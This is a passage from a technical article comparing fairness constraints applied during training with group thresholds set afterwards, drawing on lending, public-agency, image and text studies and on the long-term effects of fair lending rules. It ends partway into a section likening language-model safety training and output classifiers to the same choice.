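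In each scenario they trained 20 kinds of model. Four were ordinary boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 paired one of these with a fairness method: learned fair representations, a "correlation remover" that eliminates linear correlation between the features and the group, the two versions of the reductions method, or FairGBM. They trained each kind 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per scenario.

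1. Train all the models on 60% of the records.
2. On another 20%, unprocess every model and pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. On the same records, find the best group thresholds for that one model under equalized odds, for every slack from zero up to the model's own gap, in steps of one point.
4. On the last 20%, compare the results with all 1,000 original models.

In all 11 scenarios, post-processing that single model matched or beat every other model at every level of slack, within 95% confidence intervals. If anything, the comparison favored the other methods, because some of the 1,000 models will do well on the test records by luck. Hardt and colleagues' bound implies this result for scores close to the true probabilities, and no cases like Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples appeared. The most accurate model on every census task used boosted trees, which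 generally do well on tabular data.

The 11 scenarios are weaker evidence than 11 independent tests would be, because ten come from the same survey. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model's gap was already below 10 points on four of the five tasks and below 1 point on two, so no method had much to correct. Han and colleagues also advise against testing fairness methods on the employment, insurance and moving tasks with two groups, because ordinary predictors accept the groups at nearly the same rate. On the medical data, the confidence intervals were wide enough to hide real differences between methods. The income and commuting tasks with four groups therefore provide stronger evidence than the rest.

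### Constrained models whose scores were the best

On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate score came from a model that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method. The model was boosted trees in all three cases, combined with the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and with the grid search version of the reductions method for moving house. The fairness method had clearly not damaged the score in these cases. The practical advice is therefore to use the most accurate score, however the developer trained it, and choose the thresholds afterwards.

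Cruz and Hardt trained six kinds of boosted-tree model, five of them with a fairness method. If all six were equally good, one of the five would come first on most tasks by chance, so such a result does not mean that constraints improve scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may also have helped, since some fairness methods take much longer to train than ordinary boosted trees.

A more direct test is to unprocess many constrained models and see whether they become as accurate as ordinary ones. On the income task, models trained with FairGBM or the reductions method had smaller gaps and lower accuracy than ordinary models, with hardly any overlap. After unprocessing, the two sets of models overlapped in both accuracy and gap. The constraint had mostly changed the models' cutoffs between acceptance and refusal, and the scores had kept their information.

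Pfohl and colleagues found the opposite in clinical data, where stronger penalties steadily worsened the ranking of patients within every group. One likely reason is that many of their penalties pushed the scores of different groups together, whereas FairGBM and the reductions method constrain only the decisions. Cruz and Hardt's datasets were also larger than most clinical ones.

The study covers only tabular data and equalized odds, and it assumes that the decision maker knows everyone's group and is allowed to use it. A lender who is not allowed to set thresholds by group cannot use the study's main recommendation.

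### When the constraint applies at the wrong cut-off

Many public agencies have a fixed number of places and offer them to the people with the highest scores, rather than accepting everyone above a fixed probability. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared methods on four such problems, three of them from their own work with governments.

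| Problem | Selected cases | Groups defined by |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people likely to return to jail | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 properties likely to have violations | Median income |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students likely to leave | Age relative to grade |
| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects likely to miss their funding goal | Poverty level |

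The fairness criterion was equal opportunity, measured as the ratio between the two groups' true positive rates, and ordinary models missed it by 30% to 100%. Lamba and colleagues then trained models under a constraint developed by Zafar and colleagues, with almost no slack. Disparities shrank only slightly on three problems and grew on the fourth, school dropout.

The reason was that the constraint equalized error rates at the model's own decision boundary, a probability of about 1/2, while an agency with few places uses a much higher threshold. Suppose 100 people in each group need help, and 60 in each score above 0.5, which satisfies the constraint. If 30 of those in group A but only 10 of those in group B score above 0.8, an agency that can help only people above 0.8 will reach three times as many in group A as in group B.

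Group thresholds do not have this problem because the agency sets them at the cut-off it will use. Lamba and colleagues used one period's records to choose how many people to select from each group, then applied those numbers to a later period. This removed the disparities entirely in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision (the share of selected people who needed help). The loss was negligible probably because need far exceeded the number of places. If thousands of people have similarly high risks, an agency can swap some for others without selecting people who are less likely to need help.

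Other approaches were less reliable. Removing the group attribute made the jail model slightly less fair on average. Choosing the fairest of many ordinary models could eliminate the crowdfunding disparity, but only by giving up nearly half of the precision. Lamba and colleagues also applied group thresholds to models already trained with resampling or constraints. This removed the disparities, but the models were no more accurate than ordinary ones with the same adjustment.

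Lamba and colleagues point out that these results are evidence against constraining at the wrong cut-off, not against constrained training in general. They tested only one training method, and left out the reductions method because the available software returned yes-or-no outputs, which cannot rank people. Training with a constraint at the right cut-off would be hard because the loss jumps whenever the number of selected people changes, and they knew of no method that did it.

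### Images and text

Because a constraint on training errors does little for large networks, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, present a toolkit that chooses group thresholds on held-out records instead. Because nobody may know the group of a person in a new photo, they train the network to produce two outputs, an ordinary score f(x) and an estimate g(x) of the person's group. The network gives a positive answer when

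f(x) − t · g(x) ≥ 0

where t contains the group thresholds. Both outputs are linear functions of the same learned features, so their difference is linear too. A developer can replace the two final layers with one, and the finished network has the same structure as an ordinary one.

Delaney and colleagues compared this with training methods on the CelebA photos, using the same type of network and training process throughout. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between men and women, averaged over the attributes in each set.

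| Method | Attributes that depend on gender: accuracy, gap | Inconsistently labelled attributes: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7%, 26.4 points | 83.0%, 21.9 points |
| Adversarial training | 86.1%, 25.0 points | 82.5%, 29.1 points |
| Predicting attribute and gender jointly | 86.6%, 21.9 points | 83.1%, 25.3 points |
| Separate classifiers on shared features | 85.6%, 6.5 points | 82.3%, 17.2 points |
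| Group thresholds on held-out photos | 85.8%, 3.9 points | 82.1%, 2.4 points |

Group thresholds removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in both sets. A small loss of accuracy can still be expensive when one kind of error costs much more than the other. In the FICO data, for example, equalized odds reduced the lender's profit by about a fifth.

The results for text are weaker. In detecting hate speech on Twitter, ordinary training had an accuracy of 89.8% and a gap between the sexes of 21.4 points. The best training method reduced the gap to 13.2 points with an accuracy of 89.1%, and group thresholds reduced it to 8.5 points with 88.5%. Delaney and colleagues had required a gap below 5 points on the held-out posts, so the thresholds did not carry over well to new ones. On comments grouped by the religion they mention, a training penalty for violating demographic parity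 did as well as group thresholds chosen for the same measure of quality. The penalty had an F1 score of 44.5 and a gap of 3.7 points, and the thresholds had an F1 score of 44.4 and a gap of 3.8 points. Using the true groups instead of estimated ones did not reliably improve the results. The main obstacle was probably the small number of hateful or toxic examples, which makes every estimate unstable.

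These experiments also suggest that a fair comparison has to enforce the constraint on the same records in both approaches. On the Adult data, Delaney and colleagues trained random forests with default settings, which fit the training records perfectly. The reductions method left a gap of 7.5 points on new records, while group thresholds chosen on held-out records left a gap of 3.3 points, both with 86% accuracy. Part of the thresholds' advantage comes from the held-out records. With settings that prevented such a close fit, the two approaches performed about equally well on simple tabular data.

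### Results that favour training

Cruz and Hardt tested only a few of the many training methods. Han and colleagues tested others in 45,079 experiments on tabular data, photos and text. They found that the best overall compromise between accuracy and fairness came from a penalty called HSIC, which measures general statistical dependence between the score and the group, including kinds that covariance misses. HSIC did less well on photos than on tabular data. Adversarial training gave scattered results that developers could not control by changing the strength of the penalty. On photos and tabular data, fairness also varied more between runs than accuracy did, so a method may look better by chance in a comparison based on a single run. Neither study compares HSIC with group thresholds, because Han and colleagues did not test group thresholds and Cruz and Hardt did not test HSIC.

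The clearest evidence against Cruz and Hardt's conclusion comes from *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), which compares two training methods, EPO and FairBiNN, with group thresholds under demographic parity. Sakata and Fukuchi tried ten settings of each method, plotted accuracy against the gap in acceptance rates, and measured the area of the plot that the method's best results covered. A larger area is better. The last column shows their own method, GFB, which combines the two approaches.

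| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | Group thresholds | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace (photos) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

At least one training method beat group thresholds on three of the four datasets, but the training methods also produced more bad results. Sakata and Fukuchi measured a second area, which grows when a method's settings perform poorly, and it was smaller for group thresholds than for EPO or FairBiNN on all four datasets. A training method may do better than thresholds if the developer picks its best setting, but may do worse if the setting is picked in advance.

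Imposing constraints during training had a convincing advantage only on UTKFace, where the task is to tell whether someone is at least 30. On COMPAS and CelebA, the advantage was small compared with the variation over five runs. Cruz and Hardt had avoided COMPAS because of measurement bias and because some features leak the outcome. Sakata and Fukuchi also did not unprocess the constrained models, so FairBiNN's advantage on UTKFace may come from having learned a better score. A better score would still matter to a developer, but the remedy would then be to set group thresholds on it.

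GFB trains the network so that later changes to the thresholds recover as much accuracy as possible. Sakata and Fukuchi prove that the accuracy gained by relaxing parity equals the average of

|2p − 1|

over the whole population, counting only people whose decision changes, where p is a person's probability of a positive outcome. In the lending example, exact parity refuses an applicant in group A who has a 58% chance of repaying. Accepting her adds 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16 correct decisions on average. GFB therefore learns features that move people affected by the constraint toward the threshold for exact parity, so that even a little slack changes many of these decisions. A large gain from slack does not by itself guarantee high accuracy at exact parity, so GFB also trains for accuracy. It covered a larger area than ordinary group thresholds on all four datasets, although FairBiNN remained ahead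 on UTKFace and COMPAS.

### A training penalty applied after training

Part of the apparent difference between the approaches comes from what each one optimizes, and a developer can keep a training method's objective while leaving the original predictor alone. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, add a correction to a finished predictor's output:

corrected score = original score + T(x)

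They train only the correction T, using whatever fairness penalty the training method would have used, plus a term that keeps the corrected scores close to the originals.

For linear models this is exactly equivalent to training under the penalty. Suppose the original predictor is the linear model with the lowest average squared error. The error of any other linear model is then

original model's error + average squared difference between the two models' predictions

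If the original model's error is 0.16 and a fairer model's predictions all differ from the original's by 0.1, the fairer model's error is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. The 0.16 is fixed, so minimizing error plus a fairness penalty gives the same model as minimizing the distance from the original plus that penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues prove the same for logistic regression and other generalized linear models, with a different measure of distance.

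The proof does not cover neural networks, but experiments on them gave similar results. Ţifrea and colleagues converted training methods aimed at demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. On data that included incomes, school records and crime rates, the converted versions traded accuracy against fairness about as well as the originals. When few records included group membership, the converted versions could do significantly better. The distance term requires neither outcomes nor group membership, so it can also use all the records that lack it.

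Because T depends on a person's features, the decision maker does not need to know the person's group. The method is therefore useful to a lender who cannot apply group thresholds. The correction can still rely on proxies for group, as can any constraint that hides the group attribute.

### Computing time

In Cruz and Hardt's study, the exponentiated gradient version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, and some runs of the reductions method took up to a hundred times as long. FairGBM added relatively little training time. Finding the group thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores had been computed. The median model finished in about 10 minutes, but slow fairness methods raised the average to 112 minutes.

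Thresholds can lose their speed advantage when there are many groups. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit tries combinations of thresholds, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. On a laptop with the Adult data, it took less than a second for two groups, including training, compared with 20 seconds for the reductions method. With five groups, the toolkit took 44 seconds and the reductions method took 47. Searching combinations lets the toolkit optimize measures that a linear program cannot handle, but for equalized odds the linear program is more accurate, and faster when there are many groups.

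Retraining adds the most computing time when the required slack changes. Sakata and Fukuchi's EPO models took 76 minutes to train on CelebA for each slack setting, or almost 13 hours for ten. An ordinary network took 30 minutes to train and GFB took 50, but each was trained only once and could then switch to a new slack in about a twentieth of a second.

### Finding the best possible tradeoff

All these comparisons rank methods against each other, so a developer cannot learn from them how much improvement is still possible. Wilms and Heitz show how to estimate that limit, the Pareto frontier, for criteria that compare a single rate across groups. Since the best rules are group thresholds on the true probabilities, the calculation needs only the distribution of those probabilities in each group. An analyst tries every combination of thresholds on a fine grid, calculates the accuracy and the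 gap for each, and keeps the combinations that no other beats on both. In the lending example, the two ranges of probabilities were enough to calculate the loss from imposing parity, without any features.

Wilms and Heitz used this to judge a training method called PF-SMG on the Adult data. They estimated the probabilities with logistic regression on 5,000 records and tested 10,000 pairs of thresholds on about 40,000 others. Their frontier was better than PF-SMG's throughout. However, PF-SMG was less accurate even without a fairness requirement. In that case, the best threshold is 1/2 for both groups and knowing the group gives no advantage, but PF-SMG had learned a blurred version of that threshold. At least part of its shortfall therefore came from a weaker base predictor, the first of the errors Cruz and Hardt describe.

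Courts and regulators could use such a frontier to check whether a company could have reached its goals with less disparity. But the estimate is only as good as the score used to compute it. If the credit union in the lending example used its own scores, it would conclude that no lender could achieve parity with an error rate below 35%, while the bank, with better features, was already at 30%. A company that wants to defend a large disparity therefore has a reason to present a weak score, so whoever checks its claim should first try to predict the outcome more accurately.

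## Checking whether the constraint helps the people it is meant for

A predictor can satisfy a fairness constraint exactly and still harm the group its designers wanted to protect. Accepting more people from a group helps them only if acceptance is good for them, and a loan usually isn't good for a borrower who defaults on it. This applies whether the lender trained the predictor under the constraint or adjusted its outputs, because only the decisions affect borrowers. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when common constraints leave a disadvantaged group better or worse off after the loans are repaid or defaulted on.

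### When a loan helps the borrower

Liu and colleagues measure a borrower's outcome by the change in their credit score. In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75·p − 150·(1 − p) = 225·p − 150

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. The bank has a break-even point of its own. If a default costs it c times what a repaid loan earns, it profits when p is above c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4 and about 91% for c = 10.

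| Chance of repaying | Expected effect on the borrower | Bank with c = 4 | Bank with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 91% | Gain | Lends | Lends |
| 80% to 91% | Gain | Lends | Refuses |
| 67% to 80% | Gain | Refuses | Refuses |
| Below 67% | Loss | Refuses | Refuses |

A constraint can therefore help people whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and the bank's break-even point. Making the bank lend to people below two thirds harms them on average. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity accounts for this limit.

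### The outcome curve

Suppose the disadvantaged group, B, has 1,000 applicants, and the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The last column shows profit as a multiple of what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| Applicants in group B | Chance of repaying | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
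| 200 | 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 200 | 60% | −15 | −1 |
| 500 | 40% | −60 | −2 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends only to the first 100 people. This raises the whole group's average score by 100 × 52.5 / 1,000 = 5.25 points.

The outcome curve shows how this average change depends on the share of the group that the bank accepts, starting with the people most likely to repay. It climbs to 6.75 points at an acceptance rate of 30%, then falls because the remaining applicants would lose points on average if they got loans. It is back at 5.25 points at 40% and reaches zero at about 56%.

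Liu and colleagues divide the curve into regions by comparing it with zero and with what the unconstrained bank achieves. At rates between 10% and 40%, group B's average score rises more than it would without a constraint. At rates below 10% or between 40% and 56%, the score still rises, but by less than it would have, which is relative harm. Above 56%, the score falls, which is active harm.

### What each criterion can do

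An unconstrained bank never does active harm in this model, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. With the numbers above, a default must cost the bank more than twice what a repayment earns, because a default lowers the borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. The condition is reasonable for a bank that risks the whole loan to earn some interest. It would fail for a lender that charged so much that one repaid loan covered one default. Such a lender would break even on borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying, and would profit from some loans that lower the borrower's expected score.

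Suppose 60% of applicants in group A repay with 90% probability and the rest with 50%. Without a constraint, the bank accepts 60% of group A and 10% of group B. Under demographic parity, it must accept the same share of each group, and it chooses the most profitable share, which depends on the size of group B.

| Group B's share of all applicants | Common acceptance rate | Average score change in group B |
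|---|---|---|
| More than half | 10% | +5.25 |
| A third to a half | 30% | +6.75 |
| A fifth to a third | 50% | +3.75 |
| Less than a fifth | 60% | −2.25 |

When group B is small, the bank loses little by over-lending to it and would lose a lot by turning away good customers in group A, so it raises group B's approval rate to match group A's. When group B is the majority, the bank cuts group A's rate instead, and group B gains nothing. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity can harm group B if the group is small enough and lending to it at group A's unconstrained rate would lower its average score.

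Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend too much, for the same reason. In this example, if group B makes up 10% of applicants, the bank accepts 63% of the group under equal opportunity, which is even more harmful than parity. If group B makes up 15%, the bank accepts 50% of it under equal opportunity, which raises scores, and 60% under parity, which lowers them. Liu and colleagues likewise found some settings where equal opportunity helps and parity harms, and others where the reverse is true.

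Equal opportunity is safer than parity in at least one class of cases. In these cases, group B's scores have the same distribution as group A's but shifted lower, the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in group B who scores above the group's average would raise that average. Equal opportunity then improves group B's scores whenever parity does, and also in some cases where parity lowers them.

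Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, which parity never does. This happens when group B has a lower acceptance rate but a higher true positive rate, because its applicants are either very safe or very risky. Suppose 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants each have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 700 have a 10% chance. Without a constraint, the bank accepts only the 300, and so lends to 79% of the group's applicants who would repay, compared with 73% in group A. Unless group B is much larger than group A, the cheapest way to equalize these rates is to refuse about 24 of the 300, each of whom had a 90% chance of repaying.

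### The credit simulation

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the FICO scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They kept only black and white borrowers and set their shares of the population at 18% and 82%. They used the data to estimate each group's chance of repayment at each score.

With a loss ratio of four, demographic parity did active harm by lowering the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed their scores by about as much as unconstrained lending did, and neither did active harm. With a ratio of ten, no rule did active harm. At that ratio the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment, so it is strict with white borrowers too, and parity raises the lending rate for black borrowers to a lower level than it does with a ratio of four.

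The same constraint can therefore help or harm borrowers, depending on the lender's costs, which outsiders rarely know. The result also depends on the assumed score changes of 75 and 150 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 300 points, the borrower's break-even repayment probability would be 80%, and any loan below the less strict bank's threshold would do harm. Liu's *delayedimpact* repository contains the code, so anyone can rerun the simulation with other values.

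### Penalties, underestimated scores and a direct target

Liu and colleagues show that a penalty for the gap between groups leads to the same overall conclusions as an exact constraint, because the decisions move from the unconstrained rule toward the fully constrained one as the penalty grows. But the decisions at intermediate penalties can matter. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants in the worked example, and the bank subtracts λ times the gap in acceptance rates from its average profit per applicant.

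| Penalty λ | Acceptance rate in group B | Average score change in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 10% | +5.25 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 30% | +6.75 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 50% | +3.75 |
| Above 0.2 | 60% | −2.25 |

The weakest penalty that has any effect is best for group B. A developer who tuned λ until the gap disappeared would set a stronger penalty than that.

The case for a constraint is stronger if the bank underestimates group B. Suppose the bank estimates that applicants who repay 90% of the time repay only 75% of the time. Without a constraint, it refuses the whole group and the group's average score stays the same, whereas accepting any share up to 56% would raise it. Under parity, the bank also accepts fewer people from a group it underestimates, so it is less likely to accept enough of them to cause active harm.

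Data can show whether a lender underestimates a group's creditworthiness, and the answer can differ between groups. At one large US fintech platform, profits on about 80,000 personal loans indicate that the underwriting model overestimated the risk of lending to women but underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The argument that a constraint corrects such underestimates of creditworthiness would support one that favors women on this platform, but not one that favors Black borrowers.

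A bank that can predict what loans do to borrowers can maximize group B's average gain directly, within a budget for lost profit, without equalizing anything between the groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the best rule is again a threshold. The bank lends until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or uses up its budget, whichever comes first. In the example, reaching the peak costs the bank 100 units of profit, half a unit on each of 200 additional loans. With a budget of 60 units, it could make 120 of those loans and raise the average gain to 6.15 points. The calculation does not depend on the composition of group A.

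A lender that has to satisfy a conventional constraint can still use the same arithmetic as a check. It can list the people in group B who get loans only because of the constraint, estimate each person's chance of repaying, and compare it with the borrower's break-even point. Checking only the average can hide harm to some borrowers. At an acceptance rate of 40%, the 300 additional borrowers in the example repay 67% of the time on average and so break even as a group, but the last 100 would have been better off without a loan. A lender that trained its predictor under the constraint should make these estimates with a separate, unconstrained predictor, because the constrained scores may no longer be probabilities.

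### When refusal also does harm

The model assumes that refusal does not change an applicant's score. In reality a refused application may lower it slightly, and the applicant may also have to go without something the loan would have paid for. Liu and colleagues note that it is easy to include such a cost. If refusal costs r points, a loan is better than a refusal when

225·p − 150 + r > 0

With r = 15, the borrower's break-even point falls from 67% to 60%. The more borrowers lose when they are refused, the more generous a constraint can be before it harms them.

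Refusal may also drive people away. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated applicants who could apply for a loan five times and see what happened to ten neighbors, eight from their own group. Applicants left after two unjustified refusals in a row, or after one refusal if the lender refused their own group more often among their neighbors. Applicants whom the lender rightly refused also left.

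| Rule | Difference between groups in share still applying, round 2 | Still applying, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26.6 points | 15.0% | 0.24 |
| Equal opportunity | 4.2 points | 22.4% | 0.33 |
| Demographic parity | 9.4 points | 18.0% | 0.61 |
| Constraint on a future round | 0.8 points | 24.2% | 0.05 |

The last column measures how much the accumulated changes in applicants' features have made the two groups' outcomes diverge. Both common constraints kept more people applying than no constraint did, but the groups' outcomes diverged more. The unconstrained lender looks better than it should on this measure because many disadvantaged applicants had left and were no longer counted. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everyone in the simulation, the unconstrained lender's unfairness was higher.

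These are preliminary results on synthetic data, and some of the divergence is built into the set-up. In every round, the advantaged group's features improve by 1.0 and the other group's by 0.2, whatever the lender decides. The comparison also favors the rule in the last row, because that rule constrains nearly the same quantity that the last column measures.

### What happens over many rounds

Liu and colleagues look only one round ahead, partly because lenders redesign their systems and partly because the wider economy may matter more over longer periods. Researchers at Google extended the lending example to 100 rounds (Srinivasan 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). A bank that enforced equal opportunity in every round over-lent to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under a profit-maximizing bank. The group also received significantly more loans. Whether it was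 better off depends on how much a loan is worth compared with a good credit score, which the simulation cannot show.

The same researchers found that equal true positive rates in every round do not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of good borrowers in both groups in one year and 90% in the next. If group A has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 300 in the second, and group B has 300 and then 100, the lender accepts 80% of group A's good borrowers over the two years but only 60% of group B's.

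Over many rounds, the crucial question is how people respond to a decision. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, distinguish two possibilities. Acceptance may give people resources that help them become or stay qualified, which they call the "leg-up" effect. Or accepted people may stop trying, which they call "lack of motivation". If α is the share of a group that is qualified now, the share in the next round is

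α·g₁ + (1 − α)·g₀

where g₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both depend on how often the institution accepts such people.

For example, suppose 90% of qualified people stay qualified if accepted and 70% if refused, while 40% of unqualified people become qualified if accepted and 20% if refused. If the institution accepts 60% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, the share of people who are qualified settles at 57%. If it accepts 80% and 40% instead, the share settles at 67%. But if acceptance makes people complacent, so that the rates for accepted and refused people are swapped, the same change in policy lowers the qualified share from 62% to 55%.

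Zhang and colleagues prove that this reversal also occurs under fairness constraints. When equally qualified people in both groups have similar features but the groups respond differently to decisions, demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap in qualification rates if the leg-up effect dominates. They widen it if lack of motivation dominates. When the groups have different features but would have reached equal qualification rates without a constraint, imposing either criterion makes the rates unequal. These theorems assume that the long-run qualification rates are unique. In simulations with the FICO data in which the leg-up effect dominated, parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity. In Liu and colleagues' one-step simulation, by contrast, parity did the most harm.

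Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, also found that parity can disrupt equality that would have arisen without it. When parity does produce equality, both groups may end up less qualified. Parity can also increase the institution's long-run utility.

Other simulations give conflicting results on whether gaps grow or shrink. In *Systemic Fairness* (2023), which models several lenders, the difference in true positive rates fell steadily over repeated rounds. Good borrowers improved their scores by repaying, which made them easier to tell apart from bad ones. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes a model in which parity never lasts. Chance alone temporarily separates two groups with equal advantages, and a very small advantage for one group can separate them permanently. A lender that has reached parity would therefore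 have to keep checking whether it still holds.

### Constraining outcomes instead of decisions

If equal decisions do not reliably lead to equal outcomes, a lender could constrain the outcomes instead. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes that decisions should raise each group's average qualifications by the same expected amount over time. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), Palit, Das and colleagues tested a related idea in a simulated credit market with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. People applied more often if their group was wealthier or had recent approvals. The lender learned by trial and error and accounted for how its decisions affected who would apply next. The table shows averages over ten runs.

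| Lender's objective | Profit, millions | Final wealth gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The lender penalized for unequal true positive rates soon equalized them between men and women. The penalty then had no effect, and the lender behaved almost like the profit-only lender. Men had started out wealthier, applied more often and received four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women receiving loans fell, but this did not violate equal opportunity, which concerns only people who apply. The penalty on the wealth gap continued to have an effect because the gap tended to reopen, and it cost the lender a third of its profit.

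Two features of the simulation limit what a real lender can learn from it. Borrowers who default lose no wealth, so the over-lending that causes active harm in Liu and colleagues' model cannot hurt anyone here. This favors a rule that gives nearly everyone a loan. The results also depend heavily on the learning method. With a method that ignored how decisions affect future applications, the lender earned less than a tenth as much under the same wealth penalty, and women's wealth grew five times as fast as men's.

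A real lender would also have trouble measuring outcomes, because it sees repayment only for the people it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a learning method for this situation. In a simple simulated credit market, the method was as fair as one trained with everyone's outcomes. Ordinary fairness-aware methods did no better than one that ignored fairness, because they could not correct unfairness toward people whose outcomes were not observed.

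### Evidence from real loans

All of these studies assume how borrowers respond instead of observing it. Palit and colleagues explain why better evidence is scarce. Existing credit datasets come from a single lending policy and do not follow people through repeated decisions. To experiment on real applicants, researchers would have to use rules they expect to harm some of those applicants, which would be hard to defend ethically and could violate fair-lending law.

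Data on real borrowers confirm part of the mechanism. In a 2022 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault and coauthors studied separate credit thresholds for low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. These thresholds reduced disparities between neighborhoods but also classified more future defaulters as good risks, which could hurt both borrowers and lenders. More sophisticated prediction models improved this tradeoff. The study shows who would get loans under the new thresholds, but it doesn't measure how the loans would affect them.

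A lender could learn something about the effect of its loans without an experiment by comparing the later finances of applicants just above and just below its current threshold. These applicants are nearly alike except that some got a loan, so the comparison would include any harm from refusal. But it would show the effect only near that threshold. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment would still not know what happens to borrowers with a 60% chance, whom a strict constraint might lead it to accept.

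### Whether equal error rates are a good goal

A more basic objection, from Corbett-Davies and Goel in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), is that unequal error rates may not indicate unfair decisions. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold whose cases are easy, so it depends on how risk is distributed in the group as well as on how strictly the lender treats borderline applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality.

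In the earlier lending example, repayment probabilities run evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. A lender that knows these probabilities and accepts everyone above 1/2 makes the same decision for any two people with the same chance of repaying. Yet its true positive rate is 78% in group A and 61% in group B, and its false positive rate is 39% in group A and 22% in group B. If more very safe borrowers from group A began to apply, the difference in true positive rates would widen even though the lender treated everyone as before. To equalize the rates, the lender would have to refuse some people in group A who are more likely to repay than people it accepts in group B.

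Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) proved a related result about causal definitions of fairness, such as the requirement that race have no causal influence on a decision. In almost all cases, a policy that satisfies such a definition has an alternative that everyone who values both good outcomes and diversity would prefer. Parity has a similar defect in the first row of the earlier table, because the bank earns less, group A gets far fewer loans and group B gets no more.

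One reply is that error rates measure a burden, whatever caused it. Mittelstadt and colleagues match each measure to the harm that matters most in a given setting. Equal opportunity, for example, suits decisions where the main harm is a missed positive. They illustrate the difference between two measures by comparing the proportion of prisoners who are innocent with the proportion of innocent people who are in prison. An innocent person has good reason to care about the second proportion, even if every judge applies the same standard of proof.

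Applying the same threshold to both groups can also increase inequality. In the worked example with a loss ratio of four, the unconstrained bank does this and raises the average score by 31.5 points in group A and by 5.25 in group B, so the gap between the groups grows by about 26 points. Liu and colleagues regard such a growing gap as the way the harm of denied opportunity appears in their model. This is a reason to care about outcomes, but equalizing true positive rates is an unreliable way to improve them.

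The case for equal error rates is stronger when people can choose the behavior that the predictor tries to detect. Penn and Patty describe a result by Jung and colleagues (2020) on rules that aim to maximize compliance with the law. If inspectors penalize 60% of violators and 10% of people who comply, complying lowers a person's risk of a penalty by 50 percentage points. This incentive depends only on the two error rates, not on how many others in the person's group break the law. So if the evidence is equally informative about every group, the rule that produces the most compliance has the same error rates for all of them. The argument suits tax audits better than loans, because many borrowers default after losing a job or falling ill, which no lending rule can deter.

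## Safety constraints on language models, in training or on outputs

Developers of language models face a choice similar to the lender's. A language model is also a predictor. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by picking one token after another. Its developers want it to help with nearly everything but withhold a few things, such as instructions for making a weapon. They can change the model through safety training, which corresponds to in-processing, or use an output classifier, a separate model that checks the text and blocks some of it, which corresponds to post-processing. Some companies, including Anthropic, use both and have to decide how much to rely on each.

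### How safety training works

A model first goes through pretraining on a huge collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised safety training, the examples are harmful requests paired with the responses the developer wants, usually refusals. Training lowers the loss

−(1/N) · Σ log P(response | request)

where the sum runs over the N examples. A response that the model would have given half the time adds 0.7 to the sum, and one that it would have given once in a thousand tries adds 6.9. Examples that are unlike the model's own writing therefore tend to change it the most.

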